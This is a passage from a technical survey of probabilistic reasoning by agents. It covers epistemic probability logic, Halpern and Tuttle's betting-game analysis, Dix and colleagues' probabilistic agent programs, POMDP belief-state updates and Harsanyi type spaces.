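With all four worlds in one space, only the outcomes of the toss can be measurable, because the bit has no probability. The coin and the bit agree at one world with heads and one with tails, and the set of these two worlds is not measurable. Fagin and Halpern assign such a set its inner measure, the largest probability of any measurable set inside it. The only measurable set inside "agree" is the empty set, so the inner measure of "agree" is 0, and the same is true of "disagree". The two inner measures sum to 0 instead of 1, so the additivity axiom fails. For structures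 like this, Fagin and Halpern replace it with a more complicated axiom.

Dividing the worlds by the value of the bit solves the problem. The coin agrees with the bit if it lands heads when the bit is 1 or tails when the bit is 0. Agreement has probability 1/2 in both cases, so agent 2 knows that its probability is 1/2, even though the bit itself has no probability between 0 and 1.

Pacuit and Sack point out that both methods have drawbacks. A non-measurable set represents complete uncertainty about a probability compactly, but as the example shows, it can leave other events without a reasonable probability. Dividing the worlds restores these probabilities, but the model must then contain every probability distribution the agent considers possible, and there are infinitely many of these if the agent is completely uncertain about a coin's bias.

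### Monty Hall with an unknown host

An agent can sometimes know how to act even when a probability is unspecified. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors, say door 3, to reveal a goat, and lets the contestant switch to door 2.

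If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and the rules do not specify how he chooses. Let y be the probability that he opens door 3 in that case. The probability that the car is behind door 1 and he opens door 3 is then y/3, and the probability that it is behind door 2 and he opens door 3 is 1/3. Given that he opens door 3, the car is behind door 1 with probability y/(1 + y) and behind door 2 with probability 1/(1 + y).

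The familiar answer, 1/3 and 2/3, assumes that y is 1/2. If we leave y open, as Perry does in *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge*, the probability is between 0 and 1/2 for door 1 and between 1/2 and 1 for door 2. The contestant doesn't know either probability but knows that door 2 is at least as probable as door 1, so switching cannot reduce the chance of winning.

This knowledge depends on the model, as does that of the network sender whose designer left faulty receivers out of it. Van der Meyden considers a host who opens one of the other two doors at random and so might reveal the car. If he reveals a goat, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2, and switching makes no difference.

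### Which probability should the agent use?

Even when no probability is missing, people can disagree about which one is right. Halpern describes a case in which agent 1 tosses a fair coin and sees how it lands. Agents 2 and 3 are present but do not see the outcome. What probability should agent 2 now give to heads?

One answer is 1/2, because that was the probability before the toss and agent 2 has learned nothing since then that bears on the outcome. The logic expresses this as K_2(w_2(heads) = 1/2). The other answer is that the probability is either 0 or 1, because the coin has already landed. On this answer, K_2(w_2(heads) = 0 ∨ w_2(heads) = 1) is true, but agent 2 does not know which disjunct is true.

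According to Halpern and Tuttle, both are correct, but against different opponents. If agent 2 bets against agent 3, who is equally ignorant, it should use 1/2. If it bets against agent 1, who has seen the coin, it can safely say only that the probability is 0 or 1.

They make this precise with a betting game between an agent i and an opponent j. The opponent may offer a bet on φ, in which agent i pays $1 and gets back a payoff if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The opponent can use all its information to decide whether to offer the bet and how large to make the payoff. Agent i follows the rule of accepting any bet on φ with a payoff of at least 1/α dollars, for some fixed α greater than 0. If φ has probability α, the agent breaks even on average when the payoff is exactly 1/α dollars. The rule is safe if agent i never expects to lose money on average, whatever strategy the opponent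 follows.

Suppose agent 2 accepts bets on heads that pay at least $2. This is safe against agent 3, whose offers cannot depend on how the coin landed. But agent 1 can choose to offer the bet only when the coin has landed tails, and agent 2 then loses $1 every time it accepts. Asking for a higher payoff does not help, because agent 1 can offer $1,000 just as safely. Agent 2 also cannot protect itself by drawing conclusions from the offer, because it does not know agent 1's strategy.

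### The best assignment for each opponent

An opponent may also have partial information. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight of agent i, and the opponent learns only whether the result is low (1, 2 or 3) or high (4, 5 or 6). Agent i considers a bet that the number is even. Given what agent i knows, the probability is 1/2. But only one of the three low numbers is even, so if the opponent offers a payoff of $2 only when the result is low, agent i loses an average of 33 cents per bet. To be safe, agent i has to ask for at least $3. At $3, it breaks even on average when the result is low and makes an average profit when the result is high.

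We get this answer from the logic if we give agent i two probability spaces, one containing the low results and one the high results. The probability of an even number is 1/3 in the first and 2/3 in the second. Agent i does not know which space it is in, so the highest lower bound it knows is 1/3, which corresponds to a payoff of $3.

Halpern and Tuttle's main theorem generalises this for synchronous systems, in which every agent can tell the time. Agent i's space at a world comes from conditioning on the set of worlds that have the same inputs and that both i and j consider possible there. With these spaces, K_i(w_i(φ) ≥ α) is true exactly when it is safe for i to accept bets on φ against j that pay at least 1/α dollars. No other choice of spaces can give i a higher bound without allowing some unsafe bets.

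The reason is that the opponent can decide separately, for each set of worlds it can distinguish, whether to offer a bet. If φ had a probability below α in one of these sets, the opponent could offer the lowest acceptable payoff there and nothing elsewhere. An agent that uses larger spaces can therefore overlook possible losses, while one that uses smaller spaces is safe but too cautious. If agent i had a separate space for each of the six results of the die, it would know only that the probability of an even number is 0 or 1, and would turn down a $3 bet on which it cannot lose money on average.

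This explains the two answers about the coin. Against an opponent with the same information, agent i conditions on everything it knows, as the robot did to get 0.93. Against an opponent that knows everything that has happened, all past events have probability 0 or 1, and only future events can have probabilities in between.

The theorem does not imply that an agent should always assume a well-informed opponent. When the robot considers driving through the doorway, nobody will shut the door in response to its confidence that the door is open, so the relevant probability is the one based on the robot's own information. But in cryptography, an adversary may hold information that the agent lacks and can choose when to exploit it, so a probability based only on the agent's information could be badly misleading.

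### Inputs and timing

The opponent is one of three adversaries in Halpern and Tuttle's analysis. Another fixes everything that is not left to chance or to the players, such as the input bit. Once this adversary has chosen, only random events remain, so each way the system could develop has a definite probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive steps.

A bet has to be safe for every choice this adversary could make. In the example of the two coins, the probability of heads is 1/2 or 2/3, so agent 2 can accept bets on heads that pay at least $2 if its opponent has not seen the outcome. The probability of tails is 1/2 or 1/3, so for tails it needs at least $3. The two lower bounds, 1/2 and 1/3, add up to 5/6, and the missing 1/6 reflects agent 2's ignorance of the bit. An agent that considered both values of the bit equally probable would accept about $1.71 for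 heads and $2.40 for tails, but it could lose on either bet if its assumption was wrong.

The last adversary chooses when the bet takes place. This matters only in asynchronous systems, where an agent may not know what time it is. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times, once a second, and an agent without a clock considers a bet that the latest toss landed heads. If the time of the bet is fixed in advance, the probability of winning is 1/2. But if the adversary can choose the time after seeing all the tosses, it can pick one when the latest toss landed tails, unless all ten landed heads. The highest safe lower bound on the agent's probability of winning then falls from 1/2 to 1/1,024.

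*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* concludes that the choice of betting game is uncontroversial in synchronous systems but less clear in asynchronous ones. It discusses a well-known puzzle in which experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she cannot tell whether she has woken before, and she has to guess how the coin landed. If she wins $1 for each correct guess, always saying "tails" earns her an average of $1 per experiment and always saying "heads" only 50 cents. If each correct guess after tails is worth only 50 cents, so that she can win at most $1 in total, the two answers earn the same on average.

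### Learning about the inputs

Leaving the inputs without probabilities is a serious drawback when an agent could learn about them. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) demonstrates this with an example in which Alice chooses either a fair coin or a double-headed one and tosses it repeatedly. Bob does not know which coin she chose, and her choice has no probability. In Halpern and Tuttle's framework, Bob knows that the probability of heads on the next toss is either 1/2 or 1.

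Suppose that Bob then sees 100 heads in a row. Both worlds remain possible, since a fair coin can land heads 100 times. The probability of heads on the next toss is still 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is double-headed. So Bob knows exactly what he knew before about the next toss, and would however many more heads he saw, although he should surely now expect another.

Conditioning could help him only if he had a prior probability that the coin is double-headed. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* uses the same pair of coins to make the point. If the prior is α, then after n heads in a row the probability becomes

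α / (α + (1 − α)/2^n).

If the prior probability that the coin is double-headed is 1/2, 20 heads raise it to more than 0.99999, whereas a prior of one in a million rises only to about 0.51. After 100 heads, both priors lead to near certainty. But for any number of heads, some priors are so small that the double-headed coin remains improbable, so the observations do not determine what Bob should believe unless the prior is restricted in some way.

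The tosses still count as evidence. A run of 100 heads is 2^100 times as probable with the double-headed coin as with the fair one, and this ratio does not depend on any prior. Bob can therefore know how strongly the tosses favour one hypothesis over the other without having a probability for either.

Bob's unchanged bound is also correct as a guide to safe betting. If Alice chose the fair coin, a bet on heads that pays less than $2 loses money on average, whatever the earlier tosses were. But an agent that accepts only bets that are safe in this sense would reject a bet on heads that pays $1.99, even after a million heads.

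## Programming an agent whose state is uncertain: probabilistic agent programs

The logic of Fagin, Halpern and Tuttle describes what an agent knows about probabilities. To build a working agent, a designer also has to decide where its probabilities come from and what it should do when one of them reaches, say, 0.7. Dix and colleagues assume that an organisation already has software, such as a database or an image-recognition program, and add rules that determine the agent's actions. If the software cannot identify an object with certainty, it returns probabilities that the rules can refer to.

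### Agents on top of ordinary software

The work extends IMPACT, a multinational project that builds agents on existing code. The running example is a military surveillance agent with a store of images and a function, identify, that returns the vehicles in an image. A code call is a request to run a function. The code call surv:identify(image1) runs identify on the first image, and the condition in(X, surv:identify(image1)) is true when the object X is among the results. A developer can combine such conditions using "and", and can add numerical comparisons.

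The agent's state consists of all the data objects it holds at a given moment. This state is therefore more like a process's local state in a distributed system than a possible world, which also includes facts the agent has no information about.

Every action has a precondition, which the state must satisfy before the agent can perform it, and a list of the changes it makes to the state. The developer also writes integrity constraints, which every state must satisfy, and action constraints, which prevent the agent from performing certain actions together. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, a survey of six agent languages, illustrates this with an agent that sells oranges. The agent can ship an order only if it has enough oranges in stock, and an integrity constraint prevents it from accepting a price below its minimum.

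The rules have conclusions about actions, expressed with five operators. For an action α, Pα means α is permitted, Fα that it is forbidden, Oα that it is obligatory, Wα that the obligation to do it is waived, and Do α that the agent does it. In the survey's example, a rule makes it obligatory to ship the oranges once the seller accepts an offer.

### Queries that return random variables

In the original framework, a code call returns definite objects. Dix and colleagues add probabilistic code calls, which return random variables. A random variable in their sense is a finite set of objects together with a probability for each, where the probabilities add up to at most 1. In one of their examples, surv:identify(image1) returns two random variables:

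- T72 with probability 0.5, T80 with probability 0.4
- T60 with probability 0.3, T84 with probability 0.7

The software has found two vehicles. One is a T72 or a T80 tank, and the other is a T60 or a T84.

The probabilities for the T72 and the T80 add up to only 0.9. Standard probability theory requires a total of 1, but probabilistic agent programs allow less because in practice a distribution may be incomplete. For example, an image-recognition program might leave 0.1 unassigned because the vehicle matches neither type well. When a proof needs a complete distribution, an extra object, "none of the above", receives the remaining 0.1.

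They also require that no object appear in two random variables from the same code call. Suppose one variable assigned probability 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b, and another assigned 0.8 to b and 0.1 to c. The probability that b is in the picture would depend on what a, b and c are. If they are people, b cannot be both figures, so the two probabilities for b add up to 0.9. If they are colours of cubes and b is black, both cubes could be black. Assuming independence, the probability of at least one black cube is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82.

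"Probabilistic Agent Programs" avoids the problem by appealing to Leibniz's principle that things with all the same properties are identical. Two black cubes must differ in some way, such as their position, so the software should return them as different objects. This works well for cubes. For people, the developer could also treat "b on the left" and "b on the right" as separate objects, but the random variables would no longer show that at most one of the two can be in the picture.

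### Four ways to combine two probabilities

Conditions that involve several code calls raise another problem, because their probability depends on how the results of the calls are related, and the separate probabilities do not determine this. Suppose the agent is looking for a vehicle with a type A1 gun turret. One call identifies the vehicle as a T72 with probability 0.5 or a T80 with probability 0.4. Another gives the turret type as A1 with probability 0.3 or A2 with probability 0.65. If all T72s have A2 turrets, the probability of a T72 with an A1 turret is 0. If the two identifications are independent for T80s, the probability of a T80 with an A1 turret is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

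Dix and colleagues therefore let the developer choose a conjunction strategy, a function that takes a probability interval for each of two conditions and returns an interval for their conjunction. They define four strategies. In the table, the two intervals are [L1, U1] and [L2, U2], and the example uses [0.6, 0.7] and [0.5, 0.8].

| Strategy | Assumption | Interval for the conjunction | Example |
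|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | None | [max(0, L1 + L2 − 1), min(U1, U2)] | [0.1, 0.7] |
| Positive correlation | The conditions overlap as much as possible | [min(L1, L2), min(U1, U2)] | [0.5, 0.7] |
| Negative correlation | The conditions overlap as little as possible | [max(0, L1 + L2 − 1), max(0, U1 + U2 − 1)] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| Independence | Neither condition affects the probability of the other | [L1 × L2, U1 × U2] | [0.30, 0.56] |

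The ignorance interval goes back to George Boole. If two conditions have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability that both hold is at least 0.1, because their total exceeds 1 by that amount. It is at most 0.5, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts.

Developers can add their own strategies, provided these meet certain requirements. The result must lie within the ignorance interval. Combining an interval with [1, 1] must leave it unchanged, and combining it with [0, 0] must give [0, 0]. The order and grouping of the conditions must not matter, and raising the probability of one condition must not lower that of the conjunction.

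The authors took the idea from ProbView, a probabilistic database system, and see it as an advantage over methods that make the same assumption everywhere. They write that most Bayesian approaches assume conditional independence, while others assume that nothing is known about how events are related. However, the agent does not test the developer's assumption against its data, and two rules in the same program can make incompatible assumptions about the same pair of conditions.

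### Rules with probability thresholds

A probabilistic agent program is a finite set of rules whose conditions can carry a probability interval and a conjunction strategy. With slightly simplified names, one of the authors' rules is:

Do warn(X) ← in(I, surv:file(imagedb)) & in(X, surv:identify(I)) & in(A1, surv:turret(X)) : ⟨[0.7, 1], ignorance⟩, ¬F warn(X)

The agent sends a warning about X if there is at least a 0.7 probability that X is a vehicle with an A1 turret in one of the agent's images, and the warning is not forbidden. Another rule forbids the warning if the vehicle is within 20 units of a particular location.

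To check the condition, the agent computes an interval for the conjunction and tests whether it lies entirely within [0.7, 1]. Suppose the image is certainly in the database, the vehicle has probability 0.9 and the turret 0.75. The ignorance strategy gives [0.65, 0.75], which extends below 0.7, so the agent sends no warning. Independence gives 0.675, which is also too low. But if the developer had specified positive correlation, the result would be 0.75 and the agent would send the warning. The developer also has to choose the threshold, since the framework does not derive it from the consequences of a false alarm and a missed tank.

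Their longer example includes obligations. The agent must send a warning about every vehicle on a list of enemy vehicles. If it must warn about one vehicle, it must also warn about any vehicle it has identified with probability at least 0.5. If it sends any warning, it is forbidden to move. Suppose the list contains the T80, and the image contains a T80 with probability 0.6 and, as a separate object, a T72 with probability 0.5. The agent must warn about the T80 because it is on the list. It must then also warn about the T72, because 0.5 lies in [0.5, 1], and it is forbidden to move. If the T72's probability were 0.49, the agent would warn only about the T80.

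### Which actions the agent takes

The rules alone do not always determine what the agent does. Dix and colleagues define the possible outcomes as probabilistic status sets, sets of conclusions such as "warning about the T80 is obligatory". Despite the name, each conclusion is either in the set or not, with no probability attached, so the agent makes a definite choice even when its state is uncertain.

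A status set is feasible if it meets several conditions. It must contain every conclusion that follows from it by the rules. It must not make an action both permitted and forbidden, or both obligatory and waived, and it must respect preconditions and action constraints. The agent must do whatever is obligatory, and whatever it does must be permitted. The state that results from its actions must satisfy the integrity constraints. For example, if an integrity constraint prohibits two vehicles from sharing a position, an agent that coordinates traffic cannot move a vehicle from position 200 to 201 when another vehicle is already at 201.

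A program may have no feasible status set, for instance if one rule permits a warning and another forbids it. It may also have several. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can warn either agent a or agent b, but not both. If it does not warn b, it warns a, and if it does not warn a, it is obliged to warn b. Under a further, odd rule, if the agent warns b and opening b's regular channel is not forbidden, then opening it is forbidden. The paper lists three feasible sets.

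| Status set | Rational? | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a; opening b's channel is forbidden | No | No |
| Warn b; opening b's channel is forbidden | Yes | No |
| Warn a | Yes | Yes |

A feasible set is rational if no smaller set satisfies the same conditions, apart from the integrity constraints. If the agent warns a, it need not forbid opening b's channel, so the set with that extra prohibition is not rational.

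Each conclusion in a reasonable set must also be derivable from the rules. To test a set, we delete every rule with a "not" condition that the set contradicts, then remove the remaining "not" conditions. The set is reasonable if it is rational for the simplified program. When the agent warns b, the only rule that could forbid opening the channel applies only if opening it is not forbidden. A set that contains the prohibition contradicts this condition, so we delete the rule, and no other rule supports the prohibition. If a program has no "not" conditions about actions, every rational set is reasonable, and there is at most one such set.

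### Preconditions that must be certain

Dix and colleagues give two versions of the semantics. In the simpler one, an agent may perform an action only if its precondition has probability 1, even if the rule that recommends the action has a lower threshold. Suppose a rule recommends that the robot from the earlier examples drive through the doorway when the probability that the door is open is at least 0.9, and that this probability is 0.93 after an "open" reading. If driving through has the precondition that the door is open, the robot will stay where it is, and it will never drive through as long as its sensor can be wrong. The developer can avoid this by putting uncertain conditions in the rules instead of the preconditions.

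The same requirement makes this version very cautious about preconditions but lax about constraints, because an action constraint applies only if its condition has probability 1. Suppose the robot must not drive and swing its arm at the same time if somebody is in the doorway. If the probability that somebody is there is 0.99, the constraint does not apply. Similarly, an integrity constraint "if ψ, then χ" counts as satisfied whenever ψ has a probability below 1, however improbable χ is.

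### The ordinary states behind an uncertain one

The other version lets an agent act when a precondition is only probable. To define this, Dix and colleagues relate each probabilistic state to the ordinary, definite states it might stand for. An ordinary state is compatible with a probabilistic state if the probabilistic state gives each of its objects a positive probability and it contains at most one object from each random variable.

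In their example, the agent must identify one vehicle and one location. The vehicle is a T80 with probability 0.3, a T72 with probability 0.7 and a T70 with probability 0. The location is Loc2 with probability 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is unassigned. None of the six compatible states contains the T70.

A probabilistic Kripke structure assigns each of these states a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. Unlike the Kripke structures of epistemic logic, it has no accessibility relation, so it does not interpret an operator K_i. The structure is compatible with the probabilistic state if, for each object, the probabilities of the states containing it sum to the probability that the probabilistic state gives that object. For example, the probabilities of the states that contain the T80 must sum to 0.3.

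These totals do not determine the probabilities of the individual states. Let x be the probability that the vehicle is a T80 and the location is Loc2. Together, x and the totals determine the other probabilities.

| State | Vehicle | Location | Probability | Authors' example (x = 0.2) | Independence (x = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | T80 | None | 0.3 − x | 0.1 | 0.06 |
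| 3 | T72 | None | x − 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 4 | None | Loc2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | T80 | Loc2 | x | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 6 | T72 | Loc2 | 0.8 − x | 0.6 | 0.56 |

States 1 and 4 have probability 0 because the probabilities for the vehicle already sum to 1. State 3 cannot have a negative probability, so x is at least 0.1, and because of state 2 it is at most 0.3. Every value in this range gives a compatible structure, so there are infinitely many. The ignorance strategy gives the same range, [0.1, 0.3], for the conjunction of T80 and Loc2. The negative and positive correlation strategies give its endpoints, 0.1 and 0.3 respectively.

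Dix and colleagues prove that every probabilistic state has at least one compatible structure, which can be constructed by treating the random variables as independent. If at least two of the variables contain an object with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many compatible structures. They prove this by moving a small amount of probability between combinations of objects without changing the probability of any single object. They do not assign probabilities to the structures themselves, so in the example x has a range but no distribution.

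The missing 0.2 represents the lack of an answer, not the chance that the vehicle is somewhere other than Loc2. The paper calls the location unknown in states 2 and 3, where it is missing. It concludes that the agent cannot perform an action that requires the location to be something other than Loc2, because Loc2 is the only location that the code call can return. A developer who wants to allow for other locations has to add an object such as "elsewhere".

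An action changes each state in a structure separately. If the agent erases the T80 from its records, the states with a T80 become states with no vehicle and the others stay as they are. In the paper's example, the records then contain a T72 with probability 0.7 and no vehicle with probability 0.3. If the agent instead learned that the vehicle was not a T80, conditioning would rule out the states with a T80 and raise the probability of a T72 to 1.

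### A flaw in "executable with probability p"

Dix and colleagues call an action possibly executable if its precondition is true in some state, called a witness, that has a positive probability in some compatible structure. They call the action executable with probability p, where p is the smallest probability of any witness.

Their own example is an action that requires both a T80 and Loc2. This precondition is true only in state 5, so with x = 0.2 the action is executable with probability 0.2, as one would expect. The definition gives strange results when a precondition is true in several states. Suppose the agent can photograph the vehicle if the location is Loc2. With x = 0.2, the witnesses are state 5, with probability 0.2, and state 6, with probability 0.6. The location is Loc2 with probability 0.8, but the action is executable with probability 0.2 because the definition takes the minimum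 instead of the total.

The result also depends on irrelevant details. Suppose the agent also records whether the image is in colour, and each answer has probability 1/2, independently of everything else. Each state then splits into two equally probable ones, and the action is executable with probability 0.1. Ten such details would reduce that probability to about 0.0002, although the probability of Loc2 would still be 0.8.

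It is also unclear which structure the minimum refers to. If it covers all compatible structures, there may be no minimum. For an action that requires a T72, state 3 is a witness whenever its probability, x − 0.1, is positive. That probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no witness has the smallest probability, even though the T72 has a probability of 0.7 in every structure.

A better definition would add up the probabilities of the witnesses within each structure and take the smallest total. This gives 0.8 for taking the photograph, 0.7 for the action that requires a T72 and 0.1 for the action that requires both a T80 and Loc2.

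### Preconditions that are probable enough

The rest of the framework does not rely on this definition. Dix and colleagues define p-feasible status sets, which require a probability of at least p instead of 1. If p is 0.75, the agent may take its photograph, because the probability of Loc2 is 0.8.

When a precondition has several parts, the relation between them matters again, and the definition does not specify a conjunction strategy. Suppose that p is 0.2 and an action requires a T80 at Loc2. If the vehicle and location are independent, the probability is 0.24, so the agent may act. If their relation is unknown, the probability may be as low as 0.1. The procedure for checking integrity constraints uses the lowest probability in any compatible structure, which is cautious but takes a lot of computation.

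The threshold p applies to constraints as well as preconditions. In the robot arm example, somebody is in the doorway with probability 0.99, so with p = 0.9 the action constraint now applies. Lowering p therefore makes preconditions easier to satisfy, but it also brings more action constraints into force.

A status set that is feasible at one probability threshold can become infeasible at a lower one. "Probabilistic Agent Programs" shows this with a program whose only rule is "do α", where the precondition of α has probability 0.7. With a threshold of p = 0.8, the precondition is not probable enough for the rule to apply, so the agent may do nothing. With p = 0.6, the rule applies and doing nothing is no longer feasible.

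The requirement to satisfy integrity constraints has a weak and a strong version. The weak version requires the new state to satisfy the constraints with probability at least p. The strong version requires that the agent's actions not make the constraints less likely to hold. For example, suppose p is 0.9 and an action lowers the probability that the constraints hold from 0.95 to 0.92. The weak version allows this action, but the strong one does not. If the probability instead stays at 0.5, only the strong version allows the action.

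Both versions agree with the simpler semantics when p is 1 and the initial state is consistent. If every random variable also contains a single object with probability 1, the framework reduces to ordinary agent programs.

### The claim about uncertain beliefs

Dix and colleagues briefly compare their framework with that of Halpern and Tuttle. They grant that Halpern and Tuttle's logic lets a process know the probability of an event, which helps it make decisions. But they hold that the agent's beliefs in that logic are certain, whereas in their own framework beliefs may be uncertain, with certain beliefs as a special case. They write that their framework assigns probabilities to an agent's beliefs about events, not to the events themselves.

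The tank example shows what this might mean. In the logic of knowledge and probability, we could write K_s(w_s(T80) = 0.3), meaning that the surveillance agent knows that it gives "the vehicle is a T80" a probability of 0.3. In a probabilistic agent program, the agent's state contains a random variable in which the T80 has probability 0.3. If we regard each compatible ordinary state as a set of beliefs the agent might have, 0.3 is the probability that its beliefs include "the vehicle is a T80". If we regard the ordinary states as ways the world might be, 0.3 is the agent's credence that the vehicle is a T80. The mathematics is the same on both readings, so the paper's claim depends on which reading is right and on whether an agent in Halpern and Tuttle's logic has to be certain of its own credences.

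### Beliefs about other agents

The paper refers to a companion paper, *Meta Agent Programs* (Dix, Subrahmanian and Pick, 1999), for the argument behind its claim. Dix, Subrahmanian and Pick give agents data structures for beliefs about other agents. Agent a can have beliefs about agent b's state, about what b believes about agent c's state, about what b believes c will do, and so on. They translate each meta agent program into an ordinary agent program whose possible outcomes correspond one to one with those of the original, so software that runs ordinary agent programs can also run meta agent programs.

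The paper's abstract describes these nested beliefs without mentioning probability. In *Multiagent reasoning with probability, time, and beliefs*, Kraus and Subrahmanian (1995) had already developed logics for reasoning about other agents' probabilistic beliefs and how these change over time. Dix, Kraus and Subrahmanian (2005) later added time to the probabilistic agent framework in *Heterogeneous Temporal Probabilistic Agents*.

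If we combine meta agent programs with probabilistic code calls, an agent can be uncertain about what another agent believes. Suppose the robot's query for what the engineer believes about the door returns "open" with probability 0.7 and "shut" with probability 0.2. The robot then assigns a probability to a belief, as Dix and colleagues describe, although the belief is the engineer's. Fagin and Halpern's language can also express this, as w_r(K_e p) = 0.7, where K_e stands for "the engineer believes that" and p for "the door is open". To be uncertain about its own beliefs in the same way, the robot would need a query about those beliefs that returned a random variable.

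## Belief states in planning, game theory and robotics

The state of Dix and colleagues' surveillance agent did not determine the probability of a combination such as a T80 at Loc2. In most work on planning under uncertainty, by contrast, the agent has a belief state, a single probability distribution over complete states of the world, which determines the probability of every combination. The belief state alone represents what the agent knows and believes, and there is no operator K_i.

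Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, support this choice with the example of a combination lock. An agent that is fairly sure of the combination might try it before looking it up. Some planners of the time marked every fact as true, false or unknown, so they treated this agent like one that had no idea what the combination was. Kaelbling and colleagues add that automatic planners had not used epistemic logics, perhaps because such rich languages make efficient reasoning difficult.

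Fagin and Halpern's logic can express how confident the agent is of the combination. A planner also needs a rule for updating credences when the agent acts and observes, and the logic's axioms do not specify one.

### Updating after an action and an observation

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

- finite sets of states S, actions A and observations Ω;
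- a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- an observation function O, where O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′;
- a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for doing a in s.

The agent does not see the state. If its belief state is b, and it does a and then observes o, its new belief state b′ is

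b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the action does not change the world, this update is ordinary conditioning.

The robot at the door had a credence of 0.93 after one "open" reading. If a second reading is also "open", the products are 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486 for an open door and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004 for a shut one, and the credence rises to 0.486/0.490, or about 0.99. If the second reading is "shut", the products are 0.054 and 0.036, and the credence returns to 0.6. Each "open" reading multiplies the odds that the door is open by 9 and each "shut" reading divides them by 9, so one reading of each kind cancel out.

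Now suppose that the robot can push the door, and that a push opens a shut door with probability 0.8 and leaves an open door open. If the robot's credence that the door is open starts at 0.6, a push raises it to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 before the robot observes anything. If the sensor then reads "shut", the credence falls to 0.092/0.164, or about 0.56. Conditioning alone could not produce the rise to 0.92, because it reflects the chance that the push opened the door, not new information about the door's earlier position.

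An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how much a belief state can change while knowledge stays the same. Four squares lie in a row from west to east, and the third is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it is there, but the other three squares look alike. At first it gives each of those three a probability of 1/3. It then tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west. If a wall at either end blocks the move, the agent stays where it is.

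| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, no goal seen | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After moving east again, no goal seen | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

In the sense of K_i, the agent knows only that it is not at the goal, because every other square remains possible throughout. But after two moves it has good reason to turn around and head west.

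### Why the past can be forgotten

The update formula uses only the old belief state, the latest action and the latest observation. This loses no information, because the model assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and that the observation depends only on the action and the resulting state. Earlier events therefore matter only through their effect on the current belief state, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic. A robot that has read "open" and then "shut" has the same credence as one that has read nothing, so both assign the same probabilities to every future reading.

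This depends on including everything relevant in the state. Suppose one sensor in ten is broken and reports "open" or "shut" at random. A robot that reads "open" for the first time raises its credence that the door is open from 0.6 to 0.90. A robot that has already read "open" and "shut" also starts from 0.6, but a further "open" raises its credence only to 0.86, because the conflicting readings had increased the probability that its sensor is broken from 0.10 to 0.24. A sufficient belief state is therefore a distribution over the four combinations of door and sensor states, rather than over the door alone.

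An agent that stores only the most probable state saves memory but loses too much information about how confident it should be. For example, a robot would store "open" for a door whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.99, although it has far more reason to look again at 0.6.

Because a belief state is sufficient, planners can treat it as the state of a new decision process that the agent observes completely. The reward for action a is then Σ_s b(s) R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues explain that the agent cannot increase this reward by choosing to believe that it is in a good state, because the update formula determines its beliefs. If the model is correct, those beliefs are the true probabilities of the states.

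The drawback is that the designer has to supply a probability for everything the agent is initially unsure of. Even the input bit in Halpern and Tuttle's coin example would need a prior, whether or not anyone had grounds for choosing it.

### Types: distributions over other agents' distributions

A distribution over doors and sensors leaves out what the robot thinks the engineer believes. Game theorists need such beliefs because a player's best move can depend on what the other players expect. *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces* (Zhou, 2014) contrasts two ways of describing them. The first lists them in layers, starting with each player's beliefs about the facts, then each player's beliefs about the facts and the other players' first-layer beliefs, and so on. This description is hard to work with because the layers never end and must agree with one another.

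John Harsanyi found a more compact description in the 1960s. A type space is a set of states, each of which fixes the facts and gives every agent a probability distribution over the same set. This distribution is the agent's type at that state. Since the states also fix the other agents' types, each type contains beliefs about beliefs, to any depth.

For example, suppose that the engineer knows the robot has taken its first sensor reading but this time cannot see the door. The states are the four combinations of door and report. The robot's type assigns "the door is open" a probability of 0.93 at the two states where the report is "open", and 0.14 at the other two. The engineer's type is the same at all four states, with the probabilities 0.54, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.36 from before the reading. The engineer therefore assigns probability 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 to the report's being "open", and so to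 the robot's having a credence of at least 0.9 that the door is open. The robot is certain that the engineer assigns this probability.

Heifetz and Mongin, in *The Modal Logic of Probability*, observe that such structures resemble Kripke structures, except that they assign each world a probability distribution instead of a set of accessible worlds. Their language has an operator L_a for each rational number a from 0 to 1, where L_a φ means that φ has probability at least a. The formula L_(1−a) ¬φ means that φ has probability at most a. Unlike Fagin and Halpern's language, theirs has neither sums of probabilities nor an operator K_i.

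Probability is hard to axiomatise without sums. Heifetz and Mongin show that the axioms the economist Robert Aumann proposed for these operators are incomplete. For instance, we cannot derive from them that if φ ∧ ψ has probability at most a and φ ∧ ¬ψ at most b, then φ has probability at most a + b. Heifetz and Mongin add an axiom based on counting. If every world belongs to exactly as many events in one list as in another, the probabilities in the two lists have the same total. Lower bounds on the events in one list and upper bounds on all but one event in the other therefore give a lower bound on the remaining event.

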